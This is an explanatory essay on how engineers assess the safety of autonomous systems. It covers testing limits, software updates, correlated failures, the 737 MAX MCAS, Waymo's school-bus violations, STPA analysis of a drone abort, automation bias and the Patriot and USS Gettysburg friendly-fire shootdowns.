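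In Littlewood and Strigini's figures for a military-style command and control system, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, while the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Butler and Finelli extrapolated the trend from an experimental program whose failure probability had fallen steeply over its first six corrections. To reach their aviation target, engineers would have to remove 23 faults, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

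*Software Risk and Autonomy* (Koopman, 2018) shows how the same problem could affect self-driving cars. Suppose a car meets a situation it handles unsafely once every million miles. If there are 100 kinds of dangerous situation, each occurring once in 100 million miles, engineers will see each kind about ten times in a billion miles of testing and, with luck, correct them all. If there are 100,000 kinds, each occurring once in 100 billion miles, the same testing will reveal only about 1 per cent of them. Correcting those perfectly would raise the distance between dangerous situations from 1 million miles to 1.01 million.

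Both cars would have about 1,000 dangerous encounters during the test, so the failure rate alone can't distinguish them, but how often the same situations recur can. If the same ones keep coming back, most of the dangerous situations are probably already known, but if nearly every failure involves a new one, many more have yet to be found.

Rare situations can involve only ordinary things. Koopman's 2026 article *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* contrasts a pedestrian resting a hand on a fixed stop sign with a construction worker holding a portable one. A car should eventually drive on in the first case, but in the second it must wait for the worker to turn the sign. Training data may include many people, poles and stop signs but not this combination. Retraining doesn't always work. Koopman cites a school district that tried unsuccessfully to help Waymo's cars learn to stop for school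 buses.

Koopman's argument limits how much testing and correction can achieve, but it does not show that the starting rate is high. A car could keep encountering new rare problems indefinitely and still crash much less often than human drivers do, as Waymo's injury figures suggest. It is still an empirical question how heavy the tail of rare situations is, and Koopman puts a question mark after it on his own slide.

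### When the system or its surroundings change

All these calculations assume that the system and its use stay the same. Strigini stated this assumption when defending Kalra and Paddock's result, in a discussion quoted by Jones (2025) in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*. The assumption doesn't hold for self-driving cars, because companies keep updating the software and moving into new cities.

Suppose a fleet drives 275 million miles without a death, running ten successive software versions for 27.5 million miles each. If every version is equally safe, all the miles count and the upper bound is 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If an assessor does not know how the versions are related, only the latest version's miles count, and the bound is 10.9, ten times the human rate. Most updates leave much of a car's behaviour unchanged, so a reasonable bound usually lies between the two.

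Even a small chance of a bad update can matter more than the whole earlier record. If an update has a 1 per cent chance of introducing a fault that kills someone every million miles, it adds an expected one death per 100 million miles, which is close to the human rate. A fault this severe would show up quickly, since three million miles without a death would rule it out with 95 per cent confidence. A fault that only doubled the death rate could go unnoticed for far longer.

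Expanding to a new city raises a similar question about how much of the old evidence still applies. Jang modelled 648 Waymo crashes in four cities. Each city's estimate gave a weight of between 0.12 and 0.46 to the city's own record and the rest to the wider pattern. This predicted crashes much better than treating each city separately, so evidence from other cities is useful. Jang also developed a measure of how similar two cities are, based on their roads, land use and crash history, but testing whether it improves the predictions would require about a dozen cities with driverless service.

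War can change the conditions much more. Suppose the vehicle classifier recognises every military vehicle but mistakes one civilian vehicle in 1,000 for a military one. In a test with 5,000 of each, it labels 5,005 vehicles as military, and only 0.1 per cent of those are civilian. In a town with 100 military vehicles and 9,900 civilian ones, it labels about 110 as military, and about ten of those, or 9 per cent, are civilian. The software's error rate hasn't changed, but a soldier who relies on a "military" label is about 90 times as likely to be looking at a civilian vehicle in the town as in the test.

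An enemy will also try to raise the error rate. Koopman shows pictures of a car and a bus that image-recognition networks stopped recognising after researchers made changes too small to notice without magnification. Random tests would almost never include such pictures. An enemy who finds a disguise that works can reuse it, so failures are no longer independent and the rule of three no longer applies. An army can test against the decoys and jamming it knows about, but the enemy has good reason to invent others.

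### What other evidence can add

Simulation can overcome the shortage of time. Ten million simulated copies of Butler and Finelli's system would complete ten billion hours in about six weeks. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), a look back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini agreed that cheaper computing had made very long tests feasible. The remaining doubts are whether the simulated test is realistic and whether the program that marks each answer right or wrong is correct.

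Testers can also concentrate on dangerous cases. DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* uses the example of one car following another, where most random tests are wasted because almost every combination of speed and distance is safe. A tester could make the leading car brake hard 1,000 times as often as real drivers do, then count each resulting crash as a thousandth of a crash. The result is correct only if the tester knows how often real drivers brake hard, and it leaves out any hazard nobody thought to simulate. Farrell and colleagues describe a robot arm for grasping space debris. Its requirements appeared satisfactory in simulation, but experiments on physical equipment exposed hardware limitations.

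Conservative Bayesian inference lets an assessor use old evidence without trusting it completely. An ordinary Bayesian analysis requires a prior, a full statement of what the assessor believed beforehand, which is hard to justify. In the conservative version, the assessor states only a few beliefs they can defend, considers every prior consistent with them, and reports the lowest resulting confidence.

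*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers a car that moves from winter to summer driving in the same city. An assessor starts 80 per cent confident that the car fails in no more than one in 10,000 traffic scenarios in each season, and 90 per cent confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter. After the car completes 200 summer scenarios without failure, the assessor can be at least 84.4 per cent confident that its summer failure rate is no more than one in 1,000. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises this to about 89.9 per cent. That is roughly the increase that 120 failure-free summer scenarios would give, and further winter driving soon adds almost nothing.

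The method makes the value of the old evidence explicit, but most of the final confidence comes from the 80 per cent the assessor started with. The target of one failure in 1,000 scenarios is also modest. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues assume the software stays fixed and leave updates to future work. Salako and Muhammad cite earlier studies that cover a changed vehicle, provided the assessor has reason to believe the change was an improvement.

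Formal proof can cover every case within a mathematical model instead of a sample. It is most useful for selected properties. Koopman recommends pairing a complicated component that drives the vehicle with a much simpler checker that keeps it within safe limits. Engineers could prove that the checker always applies the brakes when the reported distance to an obstacle falls below a threshold, but the proof would not show that the sensors report the obstacle. Littlewood and Strigini made this objection in 1993, and it still holds however easy proofs become to produce. A proof that the Patriot's range gate stayed accurate enough for eight hours could have been correct, but it would not have covered a battery that ran for 100 hours.

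Staged deployment starts with few vehicles or easy conditions and expands as evidence accumulates. Salako and Muhammad describe a version called confidence bootstrapping, in which each period of safe operation supports a prediction about the next. Without other evidence, expansion would be slow. Under Littlewood and Strigini's formula, a company that has driven 90 million miles without a failure could plan only another 10 million if it wanted a 90 per cent chance of completing them without one. Staging limits the harm from a bad update, but the public still bears risk while the company gathers evidence. A small trial may also miss failures that depend on scale, such as the one Koopman raises, in which a power cut leaves hundreds of robotaxis needing human help at once.

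A safety case brings these kinds of evidence together in a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It has a main claim, narrower claims that support it, and evidence for each. Koopman outlines a simple one for testing self-driving cars with a person behind the wheel. Its supporting claims are that the driver is alert, has time to respond, and can disengage the automation. Films of drivers looking at their phones would undermine the first claim, even if the other two held. Salako and Muhammad point to a recent approach, Assurance 2.0, that requires developers to look for such counter-evidence, known as defeaters, and to keep the case up to date.

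The argument can show exactly where confidence depends on an assumption, but stating the assumption doesn't make it true. Following good engineering practice doesn't establish a particular failure rate either. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that engineers still could not agree on what reliability they could claim for software built to IEC 61508, a leading international safety standard.

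Some engineers respond that nobody should attach probabilities to design faults, because the numbers encourage self-deception. Others argue that regulators are right to certify aircraft software without proof that it fails no more than once in a billion hours, since testing cannot provide that proof. Littlewood and Strigini reply that both groups are still making a claim about how often certified systems will fail, and that stating it as a probability lets others challenge it. If the evidence falls short of the requirement, they would have the authorities refuse the system, accept it while stating openly that their confidence is limited, or relax the requirement as a political decision about acceptable risk.

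## Finding the failures that better components leave in place

Much of the evidence in a safety case concerns how individual parts perform, such as how often a sensor fails, how accurately a classifier labels vehicles, or whether a braking routine meets its specification. All of this evidence can be correct and the system can still fail, as the loss of the Mars Polar Lander showed. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, traces many such accidents to assumptions in the specifications.

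Every specification contains assumptions about how the other parts, the operators and the surroundings will behave. Testers who check a part against its specification take those assumptions for granted. If an assumption is false, or becomes false when engineers change something elsewhere, the system can be dangerous even though every part passes its tests. Making the parts more reliable doesn't help, because it only makes them follow the flawed specifications more consistently.

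*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) applies the argument to machine learning. A benchmark score describes a component. The paper argues that putting everything into one large model does not remove the interactions, because the model still depends on its inputs and on the people who use it.

A bad specification could be called a faulty component, in which case something did fail. This is partly a dispute about words, but it affects where engineers look for problems. Someone who checks each part against its specification will not discover that the specification is wrong.

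### MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward. When the angle between the wing and the oncoming air (the angle of attack) was high, the engines produced extra lift that tended to push the nose up further. Boeing added software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) to make the aircraft handle more like its predecessors. MCAS pushed the nose down by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

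Boeing first designed MCAS for high-speed manoeuvres. It acted only when both the angle of attack and the g-force were high, and it moved the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. Boeing later extended it to low speeds, where the tail has less effect, and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. Boeing also dropped the g-force condition, since a slow aircraft can approach a stall without high g-forces. After these changes, MCAS relied on one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors.

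On 29 October 2018, the sensor MCAS was using on Lion Air Flight 610 read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS responded as if the aircraft were close to a stall and moved the stabiliser for up to nine seconds at a time. The pilots could stop it with switches on their control columns, but it started again five seconds after they released the switches. They countered it more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people aboard. In March 2019 another false reading triggered MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, and 157 people died.

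Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise the movement as a runaway stabiliser, a familiar emergency, and respond within about four seconds. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, found in 2019 that Boeing had tested this assumption in a simulator without simulating the sensor failure that might cause the movement. In the real flights, the false sensor reading also made the control column shake and set off airspeed and altitude warnings. A congressional inquiry later reported that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic. Airline pilots' manuals did not explain MCAS.

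According to Kroll and colleagues, Boeing argued to regulators that the system's success on the KC-46, a military tanker, was enough to show that it was safe. But the tanker's version compared two sensors, so its good record showed little about the safety of a differently designed system on another aircraft.

MCAS only partly fits Leveson's argument, because a sensor did give a false reading, and a better sensor would have made the accidents less likely. But the software did what Boeing had specified, and that specification allowed it to push the nose down repeatedly in response to one bad reading.

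US regulators allowed the aircraft to fly again in November 2020. The revised MCAS compares both sensors and does nothing if they disagree by more than 5.5 degrees. It acts only once each time the angle of attack rises too high, and it can't move the stabiliser further than pilots can overcome by pulling back on the column. The last two changes would limit the damage even if both sensors were wrong.

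### Why backups fail together

Comparing sensors works only if they seldom fail in the same way. In 2014, two of the three angle-of-attack sensors on a Lufthansa Airbus A321 froze at nearly the same angle. The flight computers ignored the third, which was working, and the aircraft lost about 4,000 feet before the crew regained control.

A second copy of a program is a worse backup than a second sensor, because both copies make the same mistakes. Engineers tried having separate teams write programs to the same specification and taking a vote on the programs' outputs. If each program fails once in 1,000 cases and the failures are independent, two given programs fail together once in a million cases.

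John Knight and Leveson tested the assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at two universities independently wrote 27 programs for a simplified anti-missile system that decided from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 acceptance tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared their answers with a reference program's.

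Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9 per cent of the time, including six that never failed. If they had failed independently, two or more would have been expected to fail together on about 126 inputs, given their individual failure rates. The actual number was 1,255, about ten times as many, and on some inputs eight programs failed at once.

The students had not copied each other. Some inputs, such as those involving awkward geometry, were harder, and different students made mistakes on the same ones. To see how much this matters, suppose that 1 per cent of cases are hard, and that each program fails on a tenth of the hard cases and never on the others. Each program's overall failure rate is then one in 1,000.

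| | Failure rate of one program | Failure rate of a majority vote among three |
|---|---|---|
| Failures independent | 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 330,000 |
| Failures concentrated in hard cases | 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 3,600 |

Voting still helps in the second row, but by a factor of less than four instead of more than 300. Critics objected that Knight and Leveson had used students and a small program, and professional teams might well produce fewer shared failures. The experiment doesn't establish how strong the correlation will be elsewhere, but it shows that separate authorship alone doesn't justify multiplying the failure rates.

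Cars in a fleet that runs one model don't even have separately written software. Human drivers also make correlated mistakes, such as when many skid on the same ice, but their habits and attention differ. Identical cars are likely to respond alike to the same unusual scene. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026) reports that in November 2026 California's motor vehicle regulator cited an incident in which three Waymos entered the same closed construction area on a freeway.

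Correlated errors can make the worst case much worse without changing the average number of errors. If an army sends 100 drones against 100 targets, and each drone has an independent 1 per cent chance of choosing a wrong target, the army should expect one error, and ten or more would be extraordinarily unlikely. If the drones instead share a model, and there is a 1 per cent chance that the enemy has found a disguise that fools it everywhere, the expected number is still one, but in one operation out of 100 every drone attacks a wrong target. Sending a second drone to confirm the first one's identification would add little, since it would probably make the same mistake.

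### Waymo and the school buses

US drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has extended its stop arm, a folding sign on its side. In October 2025, NHTSA, the road-safety regulator, opened an investigation after media reports that a Waymo had failed to stop for such a bus (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025).

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo attributes the problem to an interaction between two features. The cars were already designed to avoid blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025 then changed how they predicted what other road users would do. Afterwards, a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus would sometimes calculate that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drive on to clear the road. Neither feature sounds dangerous by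 itself, and a test of how well the new method predicted traffic could easily have missed the problem.

Waymo deployed the release widely in mid-September, and the first known incident occurred on 22 September. Its engineers found the cause in October. They updated all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November to prioritize staying stopped for a school bus over getting out of the way. The formal recall followed in December.

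The violations continued. A letter from the Austin school district, published by NHTSA, listed 19 since the start of the school year, five of them after Waymo wrote on 5 November that software updates were in place. In one of the five, a car passed a bus while a student was still in the road. Some of those five cars may not yet have received the update, but that can't explain the later violations, on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January, reported in FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* (2026). Waymo collected data on the district's buses in December to help its cars recognise them, yet by March the district had issued 25 tickets, according to The Texas Tribune (2026).

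Waymo's vehicles evidently failed in more than one way. Waymo linked 12 citations to the interaction it had corrected, all of them before 15 November. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports nine violations in Atlanta since May 2025, a period that begins before the August release.

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a different sequence on 12 January. An empty Waymo in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus. It sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan: was this a school bus with active signals? The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. The update to the car's priorities could not have prevented this, because the assistant had told the car there was no active school bus to stop for.

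*US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that NHTSA reopened the matter on 9 November 2026 with a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles. Most of the incidents happened after Waymo finished installing the remedy, and the regulator wants to know why. Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March 2026. That is encouraging, although the period includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run. Audacy reports that the NTSB has also looked into a further Austin incident, on 25 March. The NTSB expected its investigation to take 12 to 14 months from January 2026.

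Human drivers also pass stopped school buses. Five other vehicles passed the same bus on 12 January, and Austin's school police had issued more than 7,000 citations during the school year when Waymo's total stood at 24. In CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, Waymo's chief safety officer expressed confidence that its cars did better than people around school buses. We can't tell from the citations alone, because we don't know what share of the vehicles that met a stopped bus were Waymos. If it was more than about one in 290, Waymo's violation rate was below the average, and above it otherwise.

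Human drivers seldom stop for a bus, recognise it, and then drive past the stop arm to get out of its way. They also seldom get a second ticket. FOX 7 Austin quotes a police estimate that about 98 per cent of people cited in the first semester did not receive another citation. "The Waymos were not learning," the district's assistant police chief told The Texas Tribune. The comparison is a little unfair, because all Waymos run the same driving software, which encounters far more buses than any one person does. Many of the people cited would have avoided a second ticket simply because they didn't encounter another bus. But the complaint about learning is fair, since the company knew about the failure and its cars kept repeating it.

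None of the incidents in Waymo's recall report involved a collision, but even a serious danger might not show up in crash rates for a very long time. NHTSA counts 36 children killed by other vehicles near school buses from 2014 to 2023, fewer than four a year, while Americans drive roughly 3.3 trillion miles a year. Self-driving vehicles covered an estimated 187 million miles in 2025. At that mileage, a fleet ten times as dangerous to these children as human drivers would kill about one every 500 years on average. This is a reason not to exaggerate the present harm, but it also means that nobody can rely on crash statistics to find such a failure until the fleet is much larger.

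### Searching for dangerous interactions

Leveson developed STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) to find these problems during design. A related method, CAST, applies the same ideas to past accidents. STPA starts from the harm and works back to the commands that could cause it, including commands that every part carries out correctly. It could be applied, for example, to a drone that must abort its attack when civilians appear.

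The analysts begin by listing the losses they want to prevent, which here are civilian casualties, harm to friendly forces, and failure of the mission. They then identify hazards, the states of the system that could lead to a loss. For example, the drone might continue towards an area that civilians have entered, or it might abort and come down among people somewhere else.

Next they draw the control structure, which shows who or what can command each part and what information comes back. A commander authorises the attack, an operator supervises it, and an onboard computer steers the drone. The operator receives video and the output of a person-detector. Both the operator and the computer can order an abort.

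The analysts then ask how each command could be unsafe. STPA has four standard categories:

| How the abort command could be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives it | Civilians enter the area and the drone continues |
| Giving it causes the hazard | The drone turns away and crashes on a crowded road |
| It comes at the wrong time | The order arrives when the drone can no longer turn away |
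| It ends too soon | The drone turns away, then resumes its attack while the civilians are still there |

Finally, they look for causal scenarios, the ways each unsafe command could come about. In the late abort example, the drone flies at 50 metres per second. The detector needs 1 second to flag a person, the video takes 0.5 seconds to reach the operator, the operator takes 3 seconds to decide, the order takes 0.5 seconds to return, and the drone needs 2 seconds to turn clear. The total is 7 seconds, in which the drone travels 350 metres. Every part may meet its specification, yet an operator's abort comes too late to protect anyone who appears during the last 350 metres. If the computer can abort by itself, the time falls to 3 seconds and the distance to 150 metres.

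The designers can turn this into a requirement. In 7 seconds, a person running at 5 metres per second covers 35 metres, and a car at 15 metres per second covers 105 metres. If the abort depends on the operator, the drone should begin its final approach only when there is a clear margin at least that wide around the danger area.

An abort can also end too soon. The civilians may walk behind a wall, where the detector no longer registers them, and the computer then resumes the attack. The remedy is to require a new authorisation after any abort. The Waymo failure was of this kind, since the cars stopped correctly but drove on too early.

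Jamming could block the operator's abort command while a rule tells the drone to continue if it loses contact. The operator may also be watching for the boxes that the detector draws around people, so the operator and the computer could miss the same person. Engineers use dependent-failure analysis to look for such shared causes. Farrell and colleagues describe a project that included it, alongside a hazard analysis, for a mine-inspection drone that has to retrace its path and land safely when it loses its signal. A badly executed return could itself cause a collision or even an explosion in the mine.

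STPA gives no probabilities, so it can't show that a drone is safe enough, and it finds only what the analysts think of. Leveson reports that in a trial by the US Electric Power Research Institute, STPA was the only method to identify a scenario that had already caused an accident at a nuclear plant, which the analysts didn't know about. That is impressive, but it is one case reported by the method's inventor. The analysis also goes out of date. Waymo's feature for keeping clear of buses caused no known trouble of this kind until the company changed the prediction software, so an analysis done before August 2025 would have had to be repeated.

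### When a correction reaches the whole fleet

The best counterargument is that a machine's failures are easier to correct than a person's. A ticket influences one human driver, whereas a software update changes every car in the fleet, including those that have never encountered the problem. Errors that the cars share can therefore be corrected together. Waymo updated more than 3,000 vehicles in 13 days.

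This advantage is real and may be decisive over many years, but it depends on someone noticing the failure and engineers identifying its cause. Cameras on Austin's buses recorded the violations. A failure that injures no one and isn't caught on camera could last much longer. Correcting one cause also leaves the others in place, as the remote assistant's mistaken answer showed.

The correction also has to work outside the engineers' tests. After its cars drove into freeway construction zones in the spring of 2026, Waymo restricted freeway driving. It began updating the software on 16 June and resumed freeway trips from 25 June, according to NHTSA (2026). In November its cars entered construction zones again. California then barred them from the state's freeways until Waymo could show that its corrections worked, and CBS News reports that the company restricted freeway driving in its other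 markets too.

Before it understands the cause of a failure, a company can limit the danger by keeping its vehicles out of the situations where the failure occurs. Waymo did this on freeways, but it refused the Austin school district's request to stop operating while children were boarding and leaving buses. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, asks what criteria a company should use to decide whether to keep operating when it has proof that its cars are breaking the law. Waymo could argue that replacing its taxis with human drivers for those hours would cause more injuries overall, but the district had asked for a pause of only a few hours on school days, and Koopman notes that the company could also have used safety drivers.

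Fast updates also spread new faults, which is how the school-bus failure reached the fleet. Staged deployment reduces this risk but leaves the old fault for longer in vehicles still waiting for the update.

Armies have less control over these conditions. Drones may be out of contact or running different versions of the software, and a weapon that destroys itself in the attack may leave little evidence of what went wrong. An enemy may also exploit a shared weakness before it is corrected. Even a finished correction can arrive too late, as the Patriot software fix did at Dhahran.

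## Judging what a human supervisor can still catch

Until engineers correct a failure, the last protection is often a person who watches the machine and can overrule it. How much this helps depends on the share of errors the person catches, and that share may well fall as the machine improves.

### Why supervision gets harder

The classic explanation is Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft cockpits. Designers who think operators are unreliable automate whatever they can and leave people the rest, which usually means watching for trouble and taking over when it comes. Automation therefore removes the easy parts of the job, along with the practice that prepared operators for the hard parts.

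An experienced operator can bring a plant's output to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while a novice overshoots and makes it swing back and forth. Physical skills decay without use, so an expert who has only monitored the plant for a long time may perform like a novice. They take over when something has already gone wrong, so they need more skill than usual. They also need to know what the plant is doing. Operators on manual control sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to find out, but an emergency leaves no time for this.

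Bainbridge cites experiments showing that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. An alarm can replace constant watching, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. And if a company installed a computer because it makes better decisions than people do, a person has no good way to check those decisions as the computer makes them. Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training, because their operators rarely have to intervene.

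Recent medical evidence supports the point about skill. Budzyń and colleagues (2025, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*) studied four Polish centres where doctors had begun using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. In procedures done without the AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 per cent of patients before its introduction and 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study was not randomised, so something else may explain the fall, but a fall of that size among experienced doctors is worrying.

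### Automation bias and complacency

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, or to miss what it fails to report. In *complacency*, a closely related problem, people monitor a system too little because they trust it. Both can lead to errors of commission, such as firing at an aircraft that the computer wrongly labels a missile, or errors of omission, such as overlooking a real missile because no alarm sounded.

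A 1999 study by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick compared students in a simulated cockpit who had a usually reliable computer aid with students who had none. Students without the aid responded correctly to 97 per cent of certain events, while those with it responded to only 59 per cent of the same events when the aid did not report them. When the aid gave wrong advice, students followed it about 65 per cent of the time, although other instruments showed that it was wrong.

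Wrong automated advice can mislead professionals too. In a 2025 randomised trial by Qazi and colleagues, 44 physicians in Pakistan who had received training in AI diagnosed written cases and could use or ignore a language model's suggestions. Physicians whose suggestions contained deliberate errors in half the cases scored 73 per cent, compared with 85 per cent for those whose suggestions contained none. Research on driving is less consistent. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) notes that some studies found partial automation harmed drivers' mental workload, while others found workload much the same as in manual driving.

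More automation can improve ordinary performance while making failures harder to handle. In 2014 Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. They used rank correlations, which run from −1 to +1 and measure how consistently one thing rises or falls with another. The average correlation between the degree of automation and performance was +0.51 while the automation worked, but −0.34 when it broke down and people had to take over. People's awareness of the situation also tended to decline as automation increased, with a correlation of −0.29.

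The trade-off looked sharpest when automation went from analysing information to choosing the action. The correlations were then +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for recovery. The individual results suggest that the −0.90 comes from only two experiments, so it is not a strong reason to leave the choice of action to people. Most participants across the 18 experiments were students, and Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such data can predict performance in a complex workplace. Rank correlations also give the direction of an effect without its size, so an army can't use them to estimate how many errors its own operators will miss.

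### Counting the errors that get through

If an organisation can measure the share that its operators miss, the calculation is simple:

undetected errors = cases × machine error rate × share of errors people miss

Here is a hypothetical example in which a better machine leads to more undetected errors:

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 100 | 200 |
| Machine error rate | 5% | 1% |
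| Machine errors | 5 | 2 |
| Share people catch | 80% | 40% |
| Undetected errors | 1.0 | 1.2 |

The new system is still safer per case, since it would leave only 0.6 errors undetected at the old volume. At the new volume, people would have to catch half the errors to keep the undetected total at 1.0.

The fall from 80 to 40 per cent is an assumption, but a plausible one. A supervisor who reviews 60 cases a day would see about three errors a day with the old system and about three in a five-day week with the new one. The new system therefore gives them less practice at recognising errors and more reason to expect the next case to be fine.

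Supervisors can also overrule a machine that is right. Suppose the new system handles 1,000 cases and makes ten errors. A supervisor who catches four of them but wrongly overrules 1 per cent of the 990 correct outputs removes four errors and adds about ten. Whether the supervisor does more harm than good depends on how serious each error is. Holding fire on a harmless radar track hurts no one, but holding fire on a ballistic missile could lead to many deaths.

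### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three aircrew. A US fighter that a Patriot had wrongly tracked bombed a radar in response, according to Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths*. The two shootdowns made up 18 per cent of the 11 Patriot engagements.

That percentage leaves out the many times Patriot units correctly did not fire. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, noted that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties within reach of up to 60 Patriot units. The units may have had millions of opportunities to mistake a friendly aircraft for an enemy, so even a very small error rate could produce a few shootdowns.

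In Patriot's semi-automatic mode, an operator must authorise each shot, while in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s system for defending against nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot worked in lower, more crowded airspace, where mistaken identity was much more likely, and the mode gave operators few chances to intervene. In 1992, Hawley, an Army psychologist with decades of Patriot experience, had warned the Army about relying on automatic mode.

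The first shootdown happened just before 3 a.m. local time on 23 March, as a British Tornado returned to its base in Kuwait. The battery's computer classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The classification criteria were broad enough to match a jet descending to land. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Military Aircraft Accident Summary*, they covered many such missiles from around the world instead of the threat expected from Iraq.

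The battery then checked for an IFF (identification friend or foe) signal. A ground radar sends a coded query, and equipment on a friendly aircraft should answer automatically. The Tornado didn't answer. FlightGlobal (2004) reports that investigators suspected a power failure in the aircraft's IFF equipment, which had seemed normal to the crew. The battery could not try a simpler, unencrypted IFF mode because the codes were not loaded.

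The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. Their training had focused on generic threats and had not taught them to spot false alarms. Their battery's own communications suite was still on its way from the United States, so they had a poor view of other traffic. The RAF board of inquiry thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

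The board listed eight contributory factors, including the classification criteria, the rules of engagement, crew training and the Tornado's IFF. The British minister responsible told Parliament that no single cause was to blame (Hansard, 2004). That explanation is more convincing than US Central Command's emphasis on the transponder. A dead transponder explains why the Tornado didn't answer, but not why the computer misclassified the aircraft as a missile or why the rules let the crew fire on so little information.

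After the Tornado was lost, commanders kept Patriot in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby so that people could review the situation before anything fired. On 2 April, radar interference created a false ballistic-missile track. The officer directing several batteries ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," intending only to prepare them. But the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the order removed the last obstacle to firing. According to Hawley, no ballistic missile existed, and the interceptor's seeker found a US Navy F/A-18 nearby. In CNA's account, by contrast, the battery misclassified the aircraft itself.

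An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer because there had been enough evidence to abort the engagement after launch. Hawley thought this was hindsight, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reports a briefing that supports Hawley on the training. The Army acknowledged that officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years and that some of the skills they needed to track other aircraft had "atrophied", the kind of skill decay Bainbridge had described.

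According to SpaceNews, the Defense Science Board also criticised the system as a whole, concluding that Patriot had too much autonomy, IFF performed poorly, and the military failed to combine Patriot's data with data from other sensors. The identification problem was already known, and Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* quotes the board as "puzzled" that it had never been robustly fixed.

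### USS Gettysburg and later cases

On 22 December 2024, the US Navy cruiser *Gettysburg* fired on two F/A-18 Super Hornets returning to the carrier *Harry S. Truman* in the Red Sea. The cruiser's crew had mistaken them for anti-ship cruise missiles launched by the Houthis, the Yemeni group that had attacked the carrier's strike group that night. The first jet's crew ejected before a missile destroyed it. A second missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the other jet.

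The *Gettysburg* had much more equipment for telling friend from foe than the Patriot battery in Kuwait, but little of it was working properly. Its IFF failed intermittently, and the data link that shared aircraft positions had been down for about three hours that evening. According to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the sailors on watch didn't know the IFF was faulty. The ship had also reduced its radar coverage while its helicopter landed. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) adds that the crew believed all friendly aircraft had landed, and that the system showed the two jets as "unknown".

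Navy investigators concluded that the captain's decision to fire was neither reasonable nor prudent. They also found that sailors across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent the shootdown but did not challenge the mistake forcefully enough (Task & Purpose, *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*, 2025). The *Gettysburg* had spent only seven of the previous 45 days operating with the group.

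Someone can notice an error and still fail to stop it. Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, an unofficial account by Kevin Eyer, a retired cruiser captain, reports that one operator recognised a jet from its radar emissions. The operator reported this by pressing a button instead of speaking, and the message got stuck in the software. Someone on the carrier said over the radio that the aircraft was friendly, but not insistently enough to be heard. Eyer wrote before the Navy released its findings, so these details are less certain. However, the official investigation also found that people ignored or didn't hear calls to cease fire. The share of errors caught should therefore count only those people stop in time.

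The shootdowns of 2003 and 2024 had several causes in common:

| | Tornado, 2003 | F/A-18, 2003 | Super Hornets, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistaken for | Anti-radiation missile | Ballistic missile | Anti-ship cruise missiles |
| Identification problem | No IFF reply | False track caused by interference | Faulty IFF on the ship |
| What the crew lacked | Direct links to other units | Awareness that "ready" meant "fire" | Knowledge that the IFF was faulty |
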